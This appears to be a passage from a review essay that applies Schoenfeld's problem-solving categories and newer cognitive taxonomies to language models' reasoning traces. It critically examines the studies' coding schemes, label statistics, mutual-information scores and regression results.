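Coders using the scheme must infer purposes and find boundaries, so it matters whether two of them would divide the same session the same way. Li, Zhang and colleagues justify using the framework for model traces by describing it as rigorously validated, on the grounds that it identifies critical decisions and distinguishes successful attempts from unsuccessful ones. That suggests the categories are useful, but it doesn't measure how well coders agree. A coder who knows that an attempt failed may also be more inclined to see aimless exploration in it. Neither the discussion of the theory by Li, Zhang and colleagues nor Kuzle's review of it gives an agreement figure for Schoenfeld's coders or explains how he trained them.

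Cohen's kappa is also awkward to calculate here, because the coders decide where the units begin and end. A researcher could instead compare the labels minute by minute. If coder A divides a 20-minute session into 1 minute of reading, 3 of analysis and 16 of exploration, and coder B divides it into 1 minute of reading and 19 of exploration, they agree on 17 of the 20 minutes, or 85 percent. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.7625, so kappa is only about 0.37. Kappa doesn't show that the coders disagree about whether the student analyzed the problem at all, which is the question Schoenfeld would most want to answer.

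### Later revisions

Schoenfeld's scheme can miss local signs of metacognition (awareness and regulation of one's own thinking) within an episode that lasts several minutes. A student may notice halfway through a calculation that a length has come out negative, correct the sign and carry on. The student has monitored the work, but the activity hasn't changed, so the timeline shows one unbroken bar. Kuzle reports this criticism, citing both Schoenfeld and a 1992 study by Alice Artzt and Eleanor Armour-Thomas.

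Artzt and Armour-Thomas modified Schoenfeld's scheme to study students solving problems in small groups, and distinguished cognitive from metacognitive behavior. Carrying out a calculation is cognitive, while deciding whether it is worth doing is metacognitive. The two overlap because regulating one's thinking also involves thinking, although a person can calculate without regulating anything. Kuzle, who adopted the distinction, therefore treated no episode as purely one or the other. Kuzle reports that Artzt and Armour-Thomas found that problem solving failed when students paid no attention to choosing, planning and monitoring what they did. They also found that students moved back and forth between episodes, so the categories shouldn't be read as stages in a fixed order.

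In *Patterns of Metacognitive Behavior During Mathematics Problem-Solving in a Dynamic Geometry Environment* (2013), Kuzle followed two trainee teachers as each worked alone on three unfamiliar geometry problems, using software that lets a user draw a figure and drag its parts around. Kuzle combined Schoenfeld's scheme with Pólya's and with one by Joe Garofalo and Frank Lester, and listed understanding the problem separately from analyzing it. None of these older schemes covered working with such software, so the dissertation on which the article draws added a theory of how people and tools influence each other.

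Li, Zhang and colleagues cite the 2013 article as further support for Schoenfeld because thorough analysis and planning before implementation was associated with greater success, but the support is weak because the study had only two participants. Kuzle's *Nature of metacognition in a dynamic geometry environment* (2015), a case study of one trainee teacher working on one problem, again links success to managerial decisions but questions whether metacognitive behavior is always productive. A solver who stops to take stock can interrupt a sound approach as well as a bad one, so counting these stops doesn't show how well someone controls their work.

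### Where the "monitor" category comes from

Studies that apply Schoenfeld's categories to model traces usually include one called Monitor, but two papers with the same first author differ on its origin. In September 2025, Li, Zhang and colleagues listed six original categories and said they had added Monitor themselves, for hesitation and self-monitoring between episodes. In December 2025, Li, Fan and colleagues attributed Monitor to Schoenfeld's framework, as a later addition to the original six.

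The first account fits Schoenfeld's own work better. None of the six rows in his 1992 timelines is for monitoring. Monitoring was central to his theory, but he treated it as something a solver may do during any activity, and he marked it with the inverted triangles. The second account may have arisen because he wrote so much about monitoring in the years after the scheme appeared. A 1995 model of problem solving by Carole Greenes, which Li, Zhang and colleagues review, does have a stage called "monitoring and evaluation", but it is a different framework.

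Schoenfeld's triangles sit above the bars, so a coder could record that the mathematician was analyzing the problem and commenting on his progress at the same time. When each sentence gets only one label, a sentence labeled Monitor can't also count as analysis. Monitor also has a lower threshold. Schoenfeld's triangles mark explicit comments on the state of the solution, whereas the example of Monitor that Li, Zhang and colleagues give is "But wait, hold on," which signals a pause but contains no assessment. A high share of Monitor sentences in a model's trace is therefore not comparable with a large number of triangles on a human timeline.

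### What a timeline leaves out

The constructed Game of 24 trace would take a person less than a minute to say, far too short for the sessions Schoenfeld had in mind, but it shows what his diagram omits. With sentences in place of minutes, a coder might draw it like this:

```
Comment                v
Sentence     1    2    3    4    5    6    7
Read         =
Analyze
Explore           ======    ===========
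Plan
Implement
Verify                                     =
```

The triangle, printed here as a "v", marks the remark in sentence 3 that the 7 is left over. The gap after the triangle shows the transition to a new approach. A coder who read sentence 4 as a plan to make 1 from the two 8s would put it in the Plan row and the next two sentences in the Implement row.

The timeline shows that the solver gave up one attempt and began another, but not where the second attempt started. In the trace, the solver goes back to the original numbers, 4, 7, 8 and 8. If sentences 4 and 5 had instead been "Wait, maybe subtract the 7 from the 32" and "32 − 7 = 25, which leaves 8, 25", the solver would have gone back only one step, to 7, 8 and 32. Or the solver might have continued from 7 and 24 without backtracking, with "Wait, maybe subtract the 7 now" and "24 − 7 = 17". Up to that point, all three versions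 could have the same timeline, but each has a different problem behavior graph.

The transcript sometimes shows which earlier point solvers went back to. When the student in the third session proposed starting all over, the pair were clearly returning to the beginning. But the timeline has no place to record this, and a solver who says only that an approach isn't working doesn't reveal where they will resume. This gap mattered little to Schoenfeld, who mainly wanted to know whether people stopped and how long it took them. A problem behavior graph gives the order of the steps but not their duration, so it would not show that one pair stopped after eight and a half minutes while the other was still calculating after 20.

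## Schoenfeld's categories applied to model traces

Schoenfeld could describe a 20-minute session with a few long bars on a timeline. But DeepSeek-R1 writes about 80 sentences in 24 paragraphs when it answers a question from the SAT, the American college admission test, and it may plan in one sentence, calculate in the next and check the result in a third. Li, Zhang and colleagues, who in September 2025 were the first to apply Schoenfeld's categories to such traces, had to decide how much text an episode should cover. They chose two sizes and coded every response once at each.

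### Labels for paragraphs and for sentences

The SAT's public question bank sorts its mathematics questions into 19 skills, such as linear functions and circles. Li, Zhang and colleagues hand-coded DeepSeek-R1's responses to two questions for each skill. The 38 responses contained 915 paragraphs and 3,087 sentences. For each response, annotators first labeled every paragraph as General, Explore or Verify. They then labeled each sentence with one of Schoenfeld's six categories or a seventh, Monitor.

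The scheme labels both paragraphs and sentences because one activity can take place inside another. Suppose a model has found that x = 5 and writes, "Let me verify this. I'll put 5 back into the equation. 2 × 5 + 3 = 13." All three sentences belong to a check, but the second announces a step and the third is a calculation. With a single set of labels, a coder would have to choose between Plan and Verify for the second sentence, a difficulty the researchers call "Plan during Verify". The two levels let the coder label the paragraph Verify and the sentence Plan.

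Each paragraph's label depends on the larger activity it belongs to. Once a model starts a check, every paragraph of the check counts as Verify, even one that contains only algebra. Exploration has to concern the whole problem, so a paragraph in which the model tries two ways of solving 3x = 6 in the middle of a longer solution stays General.

For a larger study in December 2025, Li, Fan and colleagues kept the seven sentence labels, added Answer and dropped the paragraph level. Their guidebook draws the boundaries as follows:

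| Label | What the sentence does | Where the label stops |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Restates the question | Any inference makes it Analyze |
| Analyze | Recalls a principle or draws a conclusion with certainty | A concrete calculation makes it Implement |
| Plan | Commits to a next step | "Let's double-check" is Verify |
| Implement | Calculates, substitutes values or lists cases | A conclusion drawn directly from a calculation is still Implement |
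| Explore | Makes a tentative suggestion or guess | A calculation that follows up the suggestion gets its own label |
| Verify | Judges whether a result or method is right | Stating the answer without judging it is Answer |
| Monitor | Pauses briefly, as in "Hmm" or "Let me think" | A "Wait" that introduces specific content takes the label of that content |
| Answer | States an answer to the whole problem, final or provisional | The result of an intermediate step is Implement |

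The rule for Explore affects the results most. If a model writes "Maybe we can try small values of n" and then spends 30 sentences on calculations that it later abandons, only the first sentence is coded as Explore. The share of Explore in a trace therefore measures how much of the text is tentatively worded, and the share of text spent on failed attempts could be much larger.

Small differences in wording can also change a sentence's label. The 2025 SAT guidebook lists sentences that coders easily misjudge. One states that two lines must cross at (4, 1) because both pass through that point, and its correct label is Analyze. Another states the same inference but begins with "Wait" and ends with "right?", which makes it Explore. The list conflicts with the definitions when it labels a slope calculation Analyze, because the definition of Analyze excludes concrete calculation. Li, Fan and colleagues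 left the list out of their version.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also drew a transition matrix from the hand-coded sentences. Apart from repeats of the same label, the strongest transitions were from Read to Analyze, from Plan to Implement and from Explore to Analyze. They published the matrix as shaded squares without numbers and describe it as showing strong alignment with human behavior. But they had no human protocols coded by sentence to compare it with, and their coding rules account for some of the pattern. The guidebook defines a plan as coming before its execution, and it limits Explore to the suggestion itself, so a sentence that develops the suggestion has to take another label.

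### The example trace, sentence by sentence

The constructed Game of 24 trace shows how the eight labels work in practice:

| Sentence | Label | Also defensible |
|---|---|---|
| (1) "I need to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8." | Read | |
| (2) "Let me try 8 × 4 = 32." | Implement | Explore |
| (3) "32 − 8 = 24, but the 7 is left over." | Implement | Verify |
| (4) "Wait, maybe use the 8s to make 1." | Explore | |
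| (5) "8 ÷ 8 = 1, which leaves 1, 4, 7." | Implement | |
| (6) "7 − 1 = 6, and 6 × 4 = 24." | Implement | Answer |
| (7) "Check: each number is used once." | Verify | |

Sentence 2 could be coded as Explore or Implement. The guidebook's definition of Explore includes trial calculations that the solver might abandon, and "Let's try" is one of the category's typical phrases. But under a later, more specific rule, a sentence containing a calculation is Implement even in the middle of an exploration, so Implement is the better choice. Sentence 3 is half calculation and half judgment. Under the guidebook, coders go by a sentence's primary function, but that rule doesn't determine which half is primary. Sentence 6 completes the solution without presenting it as the answer, so the case for Answer is weaker.

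If a second coder labeled sentence 2 Explore and sentence 3 Verify, the first three of the six transitions would change from Read→Implement, Implement→Implement and Implement→Explore to Read→Explore, Explore→Verify and Verify→Explore. Both coders would be following the guidebook, but only the second would find the alternation between trying and checking that Li, Fan and colleagues treat as typical of reasoning models.

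The result also differs from the Schoenfeld-style timeline, which put sentences 2 to 6 in the Explore row, whereas here only sentence 4 is certain to be Explore. The paragraph labels would be closer to Schoenfeld's. If the trace had paragraph breaks before sentences 4 and 7, a coder using the SAT guidebook would probably label the three paragraphs General, Explore and Verify, and the second attempt would not be split.

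### Fifteen models on olympiad problems

Li, Fan and colleagues call their method ThinkARM, for "Anatomy of Reasoning in Models", and revised their paper in 2026. They chose 100 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, keeping the same mix of mathematical branches. Fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 answered every problem, and GPT-5 labeled the resulting 410,991 sentences in batches. It received the guidebook, the problem and the earlier sentences with their labels, and gave a short reason for each new label.

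The table shows the percentage of tokens under each label for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. GPT-4o has no separate reasoning stage, and Qwen3-32B can run with its reasoning on or off.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 3.5 | 8.5 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Analyze | 30.8 | 22.7 | 25.6 | 13.0 |
| Plan | 5.7 | 13.0 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Implement | 36.4 | 40.8 | 36.9 | 65.8 |
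| Explore | 9.2 | 2.6 | 11.6 | 1.0 |
| Verify | 10.2 | 4.8 | 10.5 | 3.4 |
| Monitor | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Answer | 2.9 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Average tokens | 9,250 | 690 | 12,931 | 2,649 |

The Qwen3 columns are the most informative because the model is the same in both. With reasoning on, it wrote almost five times as much text overall, but 15 times as much Verify text (1,363 tokens per problem instead of 91) and more than 50 times as much Explore text (1,495 instead of 26). Li, Fan and colleagues describe the ordinary models as strongly weighted toward Implement. Implement made up more than 60 percent of the text from three of the five, but GPT-4o's share was close to DeepSeek-R1's. Verify separates the groups better, since it made up at least 8.9 percent of the text from every open reasoning model and less than 5 percent from every ordinary one.

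A similar mix of labels doesn't show that two models are equally good at mathematics. The smallest model in the study, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, learned from text generated by DeepSeek-R1. Its mix of 27 percent Analyze, 34 percent Implement and 11 percent Verify is close to that of its teacher, which is hundreds of times larger. The researchers take this as evidence that such training passes on the structure of reasoning as well as the answers. But a small model could equally be picking up the style of the text, including its doubts and checks, because style is easy to learn.

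The mix also depends on the problems. Li, Fan and colleagues ran four of the models on 50 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. Qwen3-32B with reasoning on devoted 56 percent of its text to Verify, compared with 11 percent on the olympiad problems. DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same share of Verify as Qwen3 on the olympiad problems but only 8 percent on GSM8K, so the olympiad problems alone would not have shown this difference between the models. With reasoning off, Qwen3 had no Verify or Explore on GSM8K. The researchers suggest that Qwen3 checks proportionally more when the calculation itself takes little work.

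### When each label occurs

To see how the labels are distributed over a trace, the researchers divided each trace into 25 parts of equal length and calculated, for every label:

share of label in a part = tokens with that label in the part / tokens with that label in the whole trace

The resulting curves have three phases, which the researchers call a "cognitive heartbeat". Read, Analyze, Plan and Explore are most frequent at the beginning, and Implement peaks in the middle. Verify rises steadily toward the end. Monitor is high at both the beginning and the end, while Answer stays near zero and then jumps at the end.

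The formula divides by each label's own total, so a rare label can produce as large a peak as a common one. Monitor, for example, rises at the end of DeepSeek-R1's traces but covers only 1.5 percent of the text overall. The curves show when each label is most likely to occur, but not which label takes up most of the text at that point.

Li, Fan and colleagues also checked whether the pattern came from averaging over different kinds of problem. They compared seven branches of mathematics and found broadly similar mixes of labels, with some differences, such as more Verify in geometry. The comparison measured only the total share of each label, so it can't show whether the phases came in the same order in every branch.

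Better support comes from *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026), which uses different categories. They come from a classification that educators devised for learning objectives, and include applying, analyzing and creating. Applying, the closest match to Implement, rose from 10–30 percent of the text to 40–60 percent in the middle of the trace, while analyzing peaked early. Because these are shares of the text at each point, they show that execution dominates the middle. Most exceptions were in Phi-4-Reasoning, which had little analyzing in the middle or at the end.

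### Loops between exploring and checking

Li, Fan and colleagues next looked for short sequences of labels that distinguish reasoning traces from other text. They recorded whether each sequence occurred anywhere in a text and scored it by mutual information, which measures how much the presence of the sequence reveals about the kind of text:

I(X;G) = Σ p(x,g) log [ p(x,g) / (p(x) p(g)) ]

Here x is 1 if the sequence occurs and 0 if it doesn't, g is the group the text comes from, and p(x,g) is the proportion of all texts with that combination. The sum runs over every combination of x and g. The score is 0 if the sequence is equally likely in both groups.

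When the researchers compared the reasoning traces with the same models' final answers, the highest scores were for Explore→Monitor (0.286), Verify→Explore (0.282) and Monitor→Explore (0.277). Explore→Monitor and Monitor→Explore also scored highest in the comparison with ordinary models' responses. The researchers conclude that reasoning models move back and forth between exploring and evaluating, while other text mostly proceeds linearly to the calculation.

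Length could produce much of this result, because a longer text has more chances to contain any given sequence. Suppose 1 in every 100 transitions is Explore→Monitor in both kinds of text. A trace with 300 transitions would then have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one, and an answer with 25 transitions would have a 22 percent chance. With equal numbers of traces and answers, the score would be about 0.32 using natural logarithms, and higher in base 2, compared with 0.286 in the study. Reasoning traces do contain a larger share of Explore, so the loops are probably more frequent in them too. Comparing rates per 100 sentences would show by how much.

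### Labels and correct answers

The researchers then asked whether the labels were related to getting the right answer. They took 500 traces from five open reasoning models and described each by its length, the share of each label, and how many times each label followed each other label. With eight labels, there are 64 possible transitions. They entered these features in a logistic regression, which estimates the odds of a correct answer:

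log(odds of a correct answer) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature, rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation, and each w is its coefficient. They used the lasso, a version that penalizes large coefficients and sets many of the weak ones to zero. Some of the largest coefficients were:

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Explore→Monitor | +0.41 |
| Explore→Analyze | +0.31 |
| Monitor→Analyze | +0.28 |
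| Total length | −0.36 |
| Explore→Answer | −0.41 |
| Explore→Verify | −0.45 |
| Share of Explore | −0.54 |

A coefficient of +0.41 means that a one-standard-deviation increase in Explore→Monitor goes with odds of success about 1.5 times as high, with the other features held constant. For the share of Explore, −0.54 means odds about 0.6 times as high. Li, Fan and colleagues interpret this as a difference in what the model does after a tentative idea. In successful traces it pauses or analyzes the problem again, and in unsuccessful ones it keeps exploring, checks too early or goes straight to an answer. They call exploration a "critical branching point", meaning that success depends on which label comes next. Their data don't show whether the model opened more than one continuation from the same state.

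The regression shows only an association, and problem difficulty is an obvious alternative explanation. Hard problems probably lead to both more exploration and more wrong answers. None of the features measures difficulty, so the share of Explore could have a negative coefficient even if exploring helped on every problem. The transition features are also raw counts, which increase with the length of the trace.

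It is also unclear how well the regression predicts, because the paper reports no margins of error and no accuracy on held-out traces, which are traces not used to fit the coefficients. The lasso kept 50 of roughly 74 features, which is many for 500 traces on at most 100 different problems. The largest coefficients give reasonable hypotheses to test in an experiment. The researchers go a little further when they suggest that developers might improve models by encouraging these patterns, since that would work only if the patterns cause success.

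### Models trained to write less

Long traces take a lot of compute, so developers have tried to train models to reach the answer in fewer tokens. Li, Fan and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with three models trained this way. L1 learned to keep to a length the user sets, ThinkPrune learned under a token limit, and the third, by Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette, learned to adjust its compute to the difficulty of the task. The columns after the first give percentages of tokens.

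| | Average tokens | Analyze | Implement | Explore | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9,897 | 26.9 | 34.4 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| L1 | 2,437 | 18.3 | 34.0 | 15.1 | 7.0 |
| ThinkPrune | 4,054 | 20.8 | 39.4 | 10.7 | 8.4 |
| Arora and Zanette | 5,312 | 28.3 | 36.9 | 8.8 | 9.9 |

L1 and ThinkPrune lost a good part of their analysis and checking, and the researchers conclude that shortening a trace changes the kind of reasoning it contains. That seems right, though the changes are less uniform than their summary suggests. They write that both models shifted toward Implement, but L1's share of Implement hardly changed. Arora and Zanette's model, which they describe as closest to the original, lost the largest share of Explore.

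They also used mutual information to find the sequences that each method had suppressed. L1 had lost the most, above all Analyze→Verify→Analyze, which scored 0.38. The top scores were 0.15 for ThinkPrune and 0.10 for Arora and Zanette's method. Of the three, L1 also produced the shortest traces and Arora and Zanette's method the longest, so the scores may again reflect length more than any selective loss of checking.

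In *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (September 2026) used the same labels to study a different way of shortening traces. Their method, ConfSFT, trains a model to predict how confident it is at intermediate points in its own reasoning. The training never rewards short traces, but it shortened them by up to 25 percent with about the same accuracy.

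To check whether the mix of labels had changed, they had to code far more text than they could cheaply send to GPT-5. They took 120,000 of the sentences GPT-5 had already labeled, trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 102,000 of them, and tested it on the other 18,000. BERT's labels agreed well with GPT-5's on the test sentences. To label a sentence, BERT uses only that sentence and the one before it.

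Hosseini and colleagues then had the classifier code 16 solutions to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, before and after each kind of training. They measured the change by total variation distance:

D = ½ Σ |share of label after training − share of label before training|

D is the proportion of the text that would have to change labels to turn one mix into the other. The full label shares that Li, Fan and colleagues report for their shortened models give a D of about 14 percent for L1, 12 percent for ThinkPrune and 6 percent for Arora and Zanette's model. Hosseini and colleagues also found large shifts for L1, ThinkPrune and On-Policy SFT, which trains a model on its own shorter solutions. ConfSFT changed the mix very little.

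ConfSFT may have disturbed the mix less because it removed much less text than L1 or ThinkPrune. But this may not be the whole explanation, since On-Policy SFT and ConfSFT shortened Qwen3-4B's AIME traces by almost the same amount, 14.0 and 14.3 percent. A small D also doesn't show which passages disappeared. If a model stopped making second attempts, and those attempts had the same mix of labels as the first, D would be zero.

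### From minutes to sentences

Schoenfeld's categories changed meaning when researchers applied them to models instead of people. When two students spent eight and a half minutes on fruitless calculation, he treated it as a single episode. In a model's trace, the same work might take up 100 sentences, each labeled separately. Most would be labeled Implement and a few Verify or Monitor, but no label would record that they all belonged to one failed attempt.

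Labeling each sentence captures corrections in the middle of a calculation, which the timeline missed. Sentence labels are also much easier to produce in large numbers, since nobody has to decide where an episode begins and ends.

But transitions now mean something else. Schoenfeld's sessions had only a few, each of them a chance to change direction. In the model studies, every pair of neighboring sentences is a transition, including two calculations in a row. Explore→Monitor can be as slight as this:

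"Maybe factor the expression." "Hmm, let me see." "x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)."

The labels are Explore, Monitor and Implement. The wording changes from a suggestion to a pause, but the model continues with the same idea and doesn't return to an earlier state. A trace could contain dozens of these transitions without any backtracking.

A model can also backtrack without producing the transition. If sentence 4 of the Game of 24 trace were missing, the solver would go straight from "32 − 8 = 24, but the 7 is left over" to "8 ÷ 8 = 1, which leaves 1, 4, 7". Both sentences can be labeled Implement, although the solver has abandoned one attempt and returned to the original four numbers. A coder has to track which numbers are available to recognize the return. The small classifier reproduces most of GPT-5's labels from two neighboring sentences, which suggests that the labels depend mainly on local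 wording, but in a real trace the state a model returns to may be hundreds of sentences back.

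## Taxonomies built from the traces or from a list of cognitive behaviors

Schoenfeld's categories describe a model's trace in terms of activities he observed in people. Another group instead read traces from DeepSeek-R1 and named the patterns that recurred. Two other groups took behaviors from cognitive science, such as working backward from the goal, and looked for them in the traces. These three newer schemes all cover returns to earlier work in some form, but they draw the category boundaries differently.

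### Phases in DeepSeek-R1's traces

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, built their taxonomy by inspecting traces by hand. DeepSeek-R1's line breaks did not reliably separate one idea from the next, so they divided each trace into longer phases:

| Phase | What the model does | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Restates the problem and what it has to find | "I need to find ..." |
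| Bloom cycle | Breaks the problem into parts and reaches an interim answer | "Hm, let me verify that..." |
| Reconstruction cycle | Reconsiders something from the bloom cycle and may reach a new interim answer; can repeat many times | "Wait", "Alternatively" |
| Final decision | Expresses confidence and gives the answer | "I think I'm confident now..." |

The bloom cycle lasts until the model reaches an interim answer, even if it changes direction several times first. In the constructed Game of 24 trace, the solver has no answer until sentence 6. Sentences 2 to 6 would therefore probably form a single bloom cycle, which would hide the abandoned attempt and the return to the original numbers. The scheme is better at recording what a model does after it has an answer.

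To check the taxonomy, the researchers applied it to 400 traces, 100 from each of four tasks: mathematics, questions with supporting text that could be wrong or distracting, grammatically confusing sentences, and harmful requests. GPT-4o labeled the traces using written rules and some human-annotated examples, and the researchers then inspected its labels. The phases fit traces from these very different tasks, but this is weak evidence that they are the right divisions, because almost any long trace that states the problem, reaches an answer and then continues will fit them. Reviewing a model's labels is also an easier test than labeling the traces independently and comparing the results.

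Marjanović and colleagues later found that Qwen3 reasons much like DeepSeek-R1 but gpt-oss reasons very differently. They also warn against reading too much into the human-like structure of DeepSeek-R1's traces, because the model was trained partly on reasoning text that DeepSeek had filtered and people had corrected.

### Old ideas and new ones

Problem definition was about the same length in all four tasks. Traces differed in length mainly because DeepSeek-R1 wrote much more reconstruction text in some tasks than in others. In mathematics, the bloom cycle was usually the longest, and later cycles tended to get shorter, with occasional long ones.

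The researchers compared long and short reconstruction cycles and found three kinds of behavior. In a re-bloom, the model breaks the problem down in a new way and follows this through to an answer. In rumination, it re-examines an idea. In an abandonment, it starts on something new and soon drops it. Re-blooms were long and most common early in the trace, while the other two were short.

One of their examples asks how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. DeepSeek-R1 began by treating the three as a block, which gives 120 × 6 = 720, the correct answer. In cycle 2 it fixed Pierre's seat instead and got 240, because it left out the seatings with Pierre at one end of the group. By cycle 13 it was again fixing people's seats and getting 240. It abandoned another idea in cycle 18, and a further re-bloom in cycle 20 gave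 480.

In a problem behavior graph, the re-bloom in cycle 2 would add a branch, while rumination would only repeat an existing arrow, as S3 did with column 2 of DONALD + GERALD.

DeepSeek-R1 also ruminated on easy problems. When asked how many bolts of fiber a robe needs if it takes 2 bolts of blue and half that much white, it quickly got 3. It then reconsidered three times what "half that much" refers to, and got the same result each time. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that the model's statements of confidence don't reflect the kind of monitoring people do. But they take their account of human monitoring from earlier literature, not from human transcripts coded with the same phases.

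To measure rumination, they calculated the share of five-word sequences in a trace that were repeats, and the variety of its vocabulary:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) / log₂ N

Here N is the number of words in the trace, and p(w) is the fraction of those words that are w. H is 1 if every word occurs once and falls as words repeat. Traces on harder mathematics problems had more repeated sequences and a less varied vocabulary.

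However, both measures depend on length. A text that uses 64 different words equally often scores 1 if it is 64 words long and 0.5 if it is 4,096 words long. If harder problems lead to longer traces, the scores could change without any increase in rumination. A model may also repeat an equation to do something new with it. The examples the researchers read closely are therefore better evidence of rumination than the scores.

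### Four behaviors in a number game

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied why reinforcement learning helps some models much more than others. They gave two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same training on Countdown, a game like the Game of 24 but with a target that varies. Both started with similarly low scores, but by the end Qwen solved about 60 percent of the problems and Llama about 30 percent.

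The researchers suspected that Qwen already had useful habits that Llama lacked. They chose four behaviors that break up a straight line of reasoning and are easy to recognize:

| Behavior | Definition | Example wording |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Systematically checking intermediate results | "Let's verify this result by..." |
| Backtracking | Explicitly revising an approach after detecting an error | "This approach won't work because..." |
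| Subgoal setting | Breaking the problem into manageable steps | "To solve this, we first need to..." |
| Backward chaining | Working back from the desired result | "To reach the target of 75, we need a number divisible by..." |

They asked GPT-4o-mini four questions about each trace, one per behavior, and had it report the number of distinct occurrences. They don't compare its counts with human ones. In the constructed Game of 24 trace, sentences 3 and 7 would probably count as verification and sentence 4 as backtracking. Sentence 4 also proposes making a 1, so it could count as a subgoal. The trace has no backward chaining, which would look like "24 is 6 × 4, so I need a 6."

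Before training, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama. The scheme became influential because the researchers also tested the effect of changing the behaviors. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve Countdown problems using only the behaviors they specified, and trained the models on 1,000 of these solutions before reinforcement learning. Llama matched or outperformed Qwen when the examples included backtracking. Its score stayed at 30 to 35 percent when the examples contained empty traces or placeholders of the same length as the real traces. Solutions that showed the behaviors but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

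This is good evidence that the behaviors help a model benefit from training, but it doesn't separate their effects. Every set of examples that showed any of the behaviors included backtracking, so the effect of verification alone remains unknown. Backtracking and verification are also hard to separate in principle. Claude was not allowed to verify answers in the "backtracking only" examples, but a solver has to notice that an attempt has failed before abandoning it.

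The placeholder traces also contained no arithmetic, which further weakened them as a control. A second experiment largely removed this problem. The researchers sorted mathematical web pages by whether they displayed the behaviors, had a model rewrite both groups in the same question-and-answer format, and trained separate copies of Llama on 8.3 million tokens from each group. After reinforcement learning, only the copy trained on pages with the behaviors caught up with Qwen.

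### Twenty-eight elements

Li, Kargupta and colleagues argue that short lists like this one make models hard to compare, because each study examines different aspects of reasoning. In the late-2026 revision of their paper, they group 28 elements as follows:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of valid reasoning | 4 | Logical coherence, compositionality |
| Metacognitive controls | 5 | Self-awareness, goal management, evaluation of overall progress |
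| Ways of organizing knowledge | 7 | Sequential, causal and spatial organization |
| Operations | 12 | Verification, forward chaining, backtracking |

GPT-4.1 marked the exact passages where each element appeared. It then scored each element 0 if absent from the trace, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. Passages can overlap, so one remark can count as both verification and evaluation, which isn't possible with one label per sentence. The score doesn't count occurrences, so a trace that clearly backtracks twice can score the same as one that does so 20 times.

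Of the 192,212 traces, 169,552 are text traces from 16 models working on 10,597 problems. Another 4,660 come from a model that answered questions about audio recordings. The remaining 18,000, about images, come from a curated dataset that other models helped to write. The total of 18 models includes this dataset as one model, although its traces aren't a record of one model solving problems.

To develop the annotation instructions, the researchers had 18 people think aloud while solving problems. Two annotators scored these pilot transcripts, and the researchers kept the lower score whenever the two differed. They then revised the instructions for GPT-4.1 over several rounds, with the same annotators reviewing its work. The pilot scores therefore can't serve as an independent test. They also came from human speech, whereas nearly all the traces GPT-4.1 later coded came from models. The paper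 gives an agreement figure of 0.593, but that figure is for a survey of which elements other research papers study.

### People and models on the same problems

The human protocols came from 236 people, who worked on 30 problems. Ten were word problems, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended cases. Fifteen models supplied one trace each per problem. Because longer traces tend to contain more elements, the researchers adjusted the scores:

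adjusted score = score × log 368 / log (number of words in the trace)

The median trace had 368 words. A score of 2 in a trace of 1,000 words becomes about 1.7. Some of the average adjusted scores were:

| | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
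| Evaluation | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The gap in coherence between correct and incorrect answers was more than four times as large for people as for models. Models' incorrect traces contained much less checking than their correct ones, so missing checks are a better sign of failure in a model's trace than confusion is. Part of the human gap may come from the grading, because GPT-4.1 both coded the transcripts and judged the answers, and it may have been less likely to accept a correct answer from a rambling transcript.

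Most elements were still more frequent in the models' traces after the adjustment, except mainly for context awareness and self-awareness. Li, Kargupta and colleagues point out that people leave well-practiced steps unsaid, which could explain some of the difference. People spoke more about their goals and limits on the open-ended cases than on the word problems, while models wrote less about both. The researchers attribute the models' behavior to training on problems whose answers a computer can check. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing models trained in different ways.

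On these 30 problems, backtracking was associated with correct answers in models but made almost no difference in people. In the larger collection, backtracking was associated with failure on algorithmic problems, which have a fixed solution procedure. Difficulty may explain the reversal, if models mostly backtrack on those problems after the procedure has gone wrong.

### Reasoning topologies

Li, Kargupta and colleagues also turned each trace into a graph whose nodes are elements. The edges show whether one element's passage follows another's, lies inside it or covers nearly the same text. Two passages count as covering nearly the same text if, for example, their start and end points differ by no more than 20 characters in total. A passage counts as lying inside another if at least 80 percent of it falls within the other. The printed formula seems to contain an error, because a short check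 in the middle of a long calculation would count as following the calculation rather than lying inside it.

The researchers then combined the graphs for each type of problem into a "reasoning topology" of at most seven elements. To find the typical topology, they started with the element that most often came first, then repeatedly took the most frequent edge to an element not yet included. For the successful topology, they used the starting element and edges most strongly associated with correct answers, and stopped when no remaining edge had a positive association.

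On algorithmic and diagnosis problems, the typical topology started with forward chaining (reasoning from known facts toward the goal), whereas the successful one started with selective attention (picking out the relevant details). The researchers conclude that models too often begin a solution before working out what matters in the problem. This doesn't apply to word problems, where the successful topologies of both people and models began with forward chaining.

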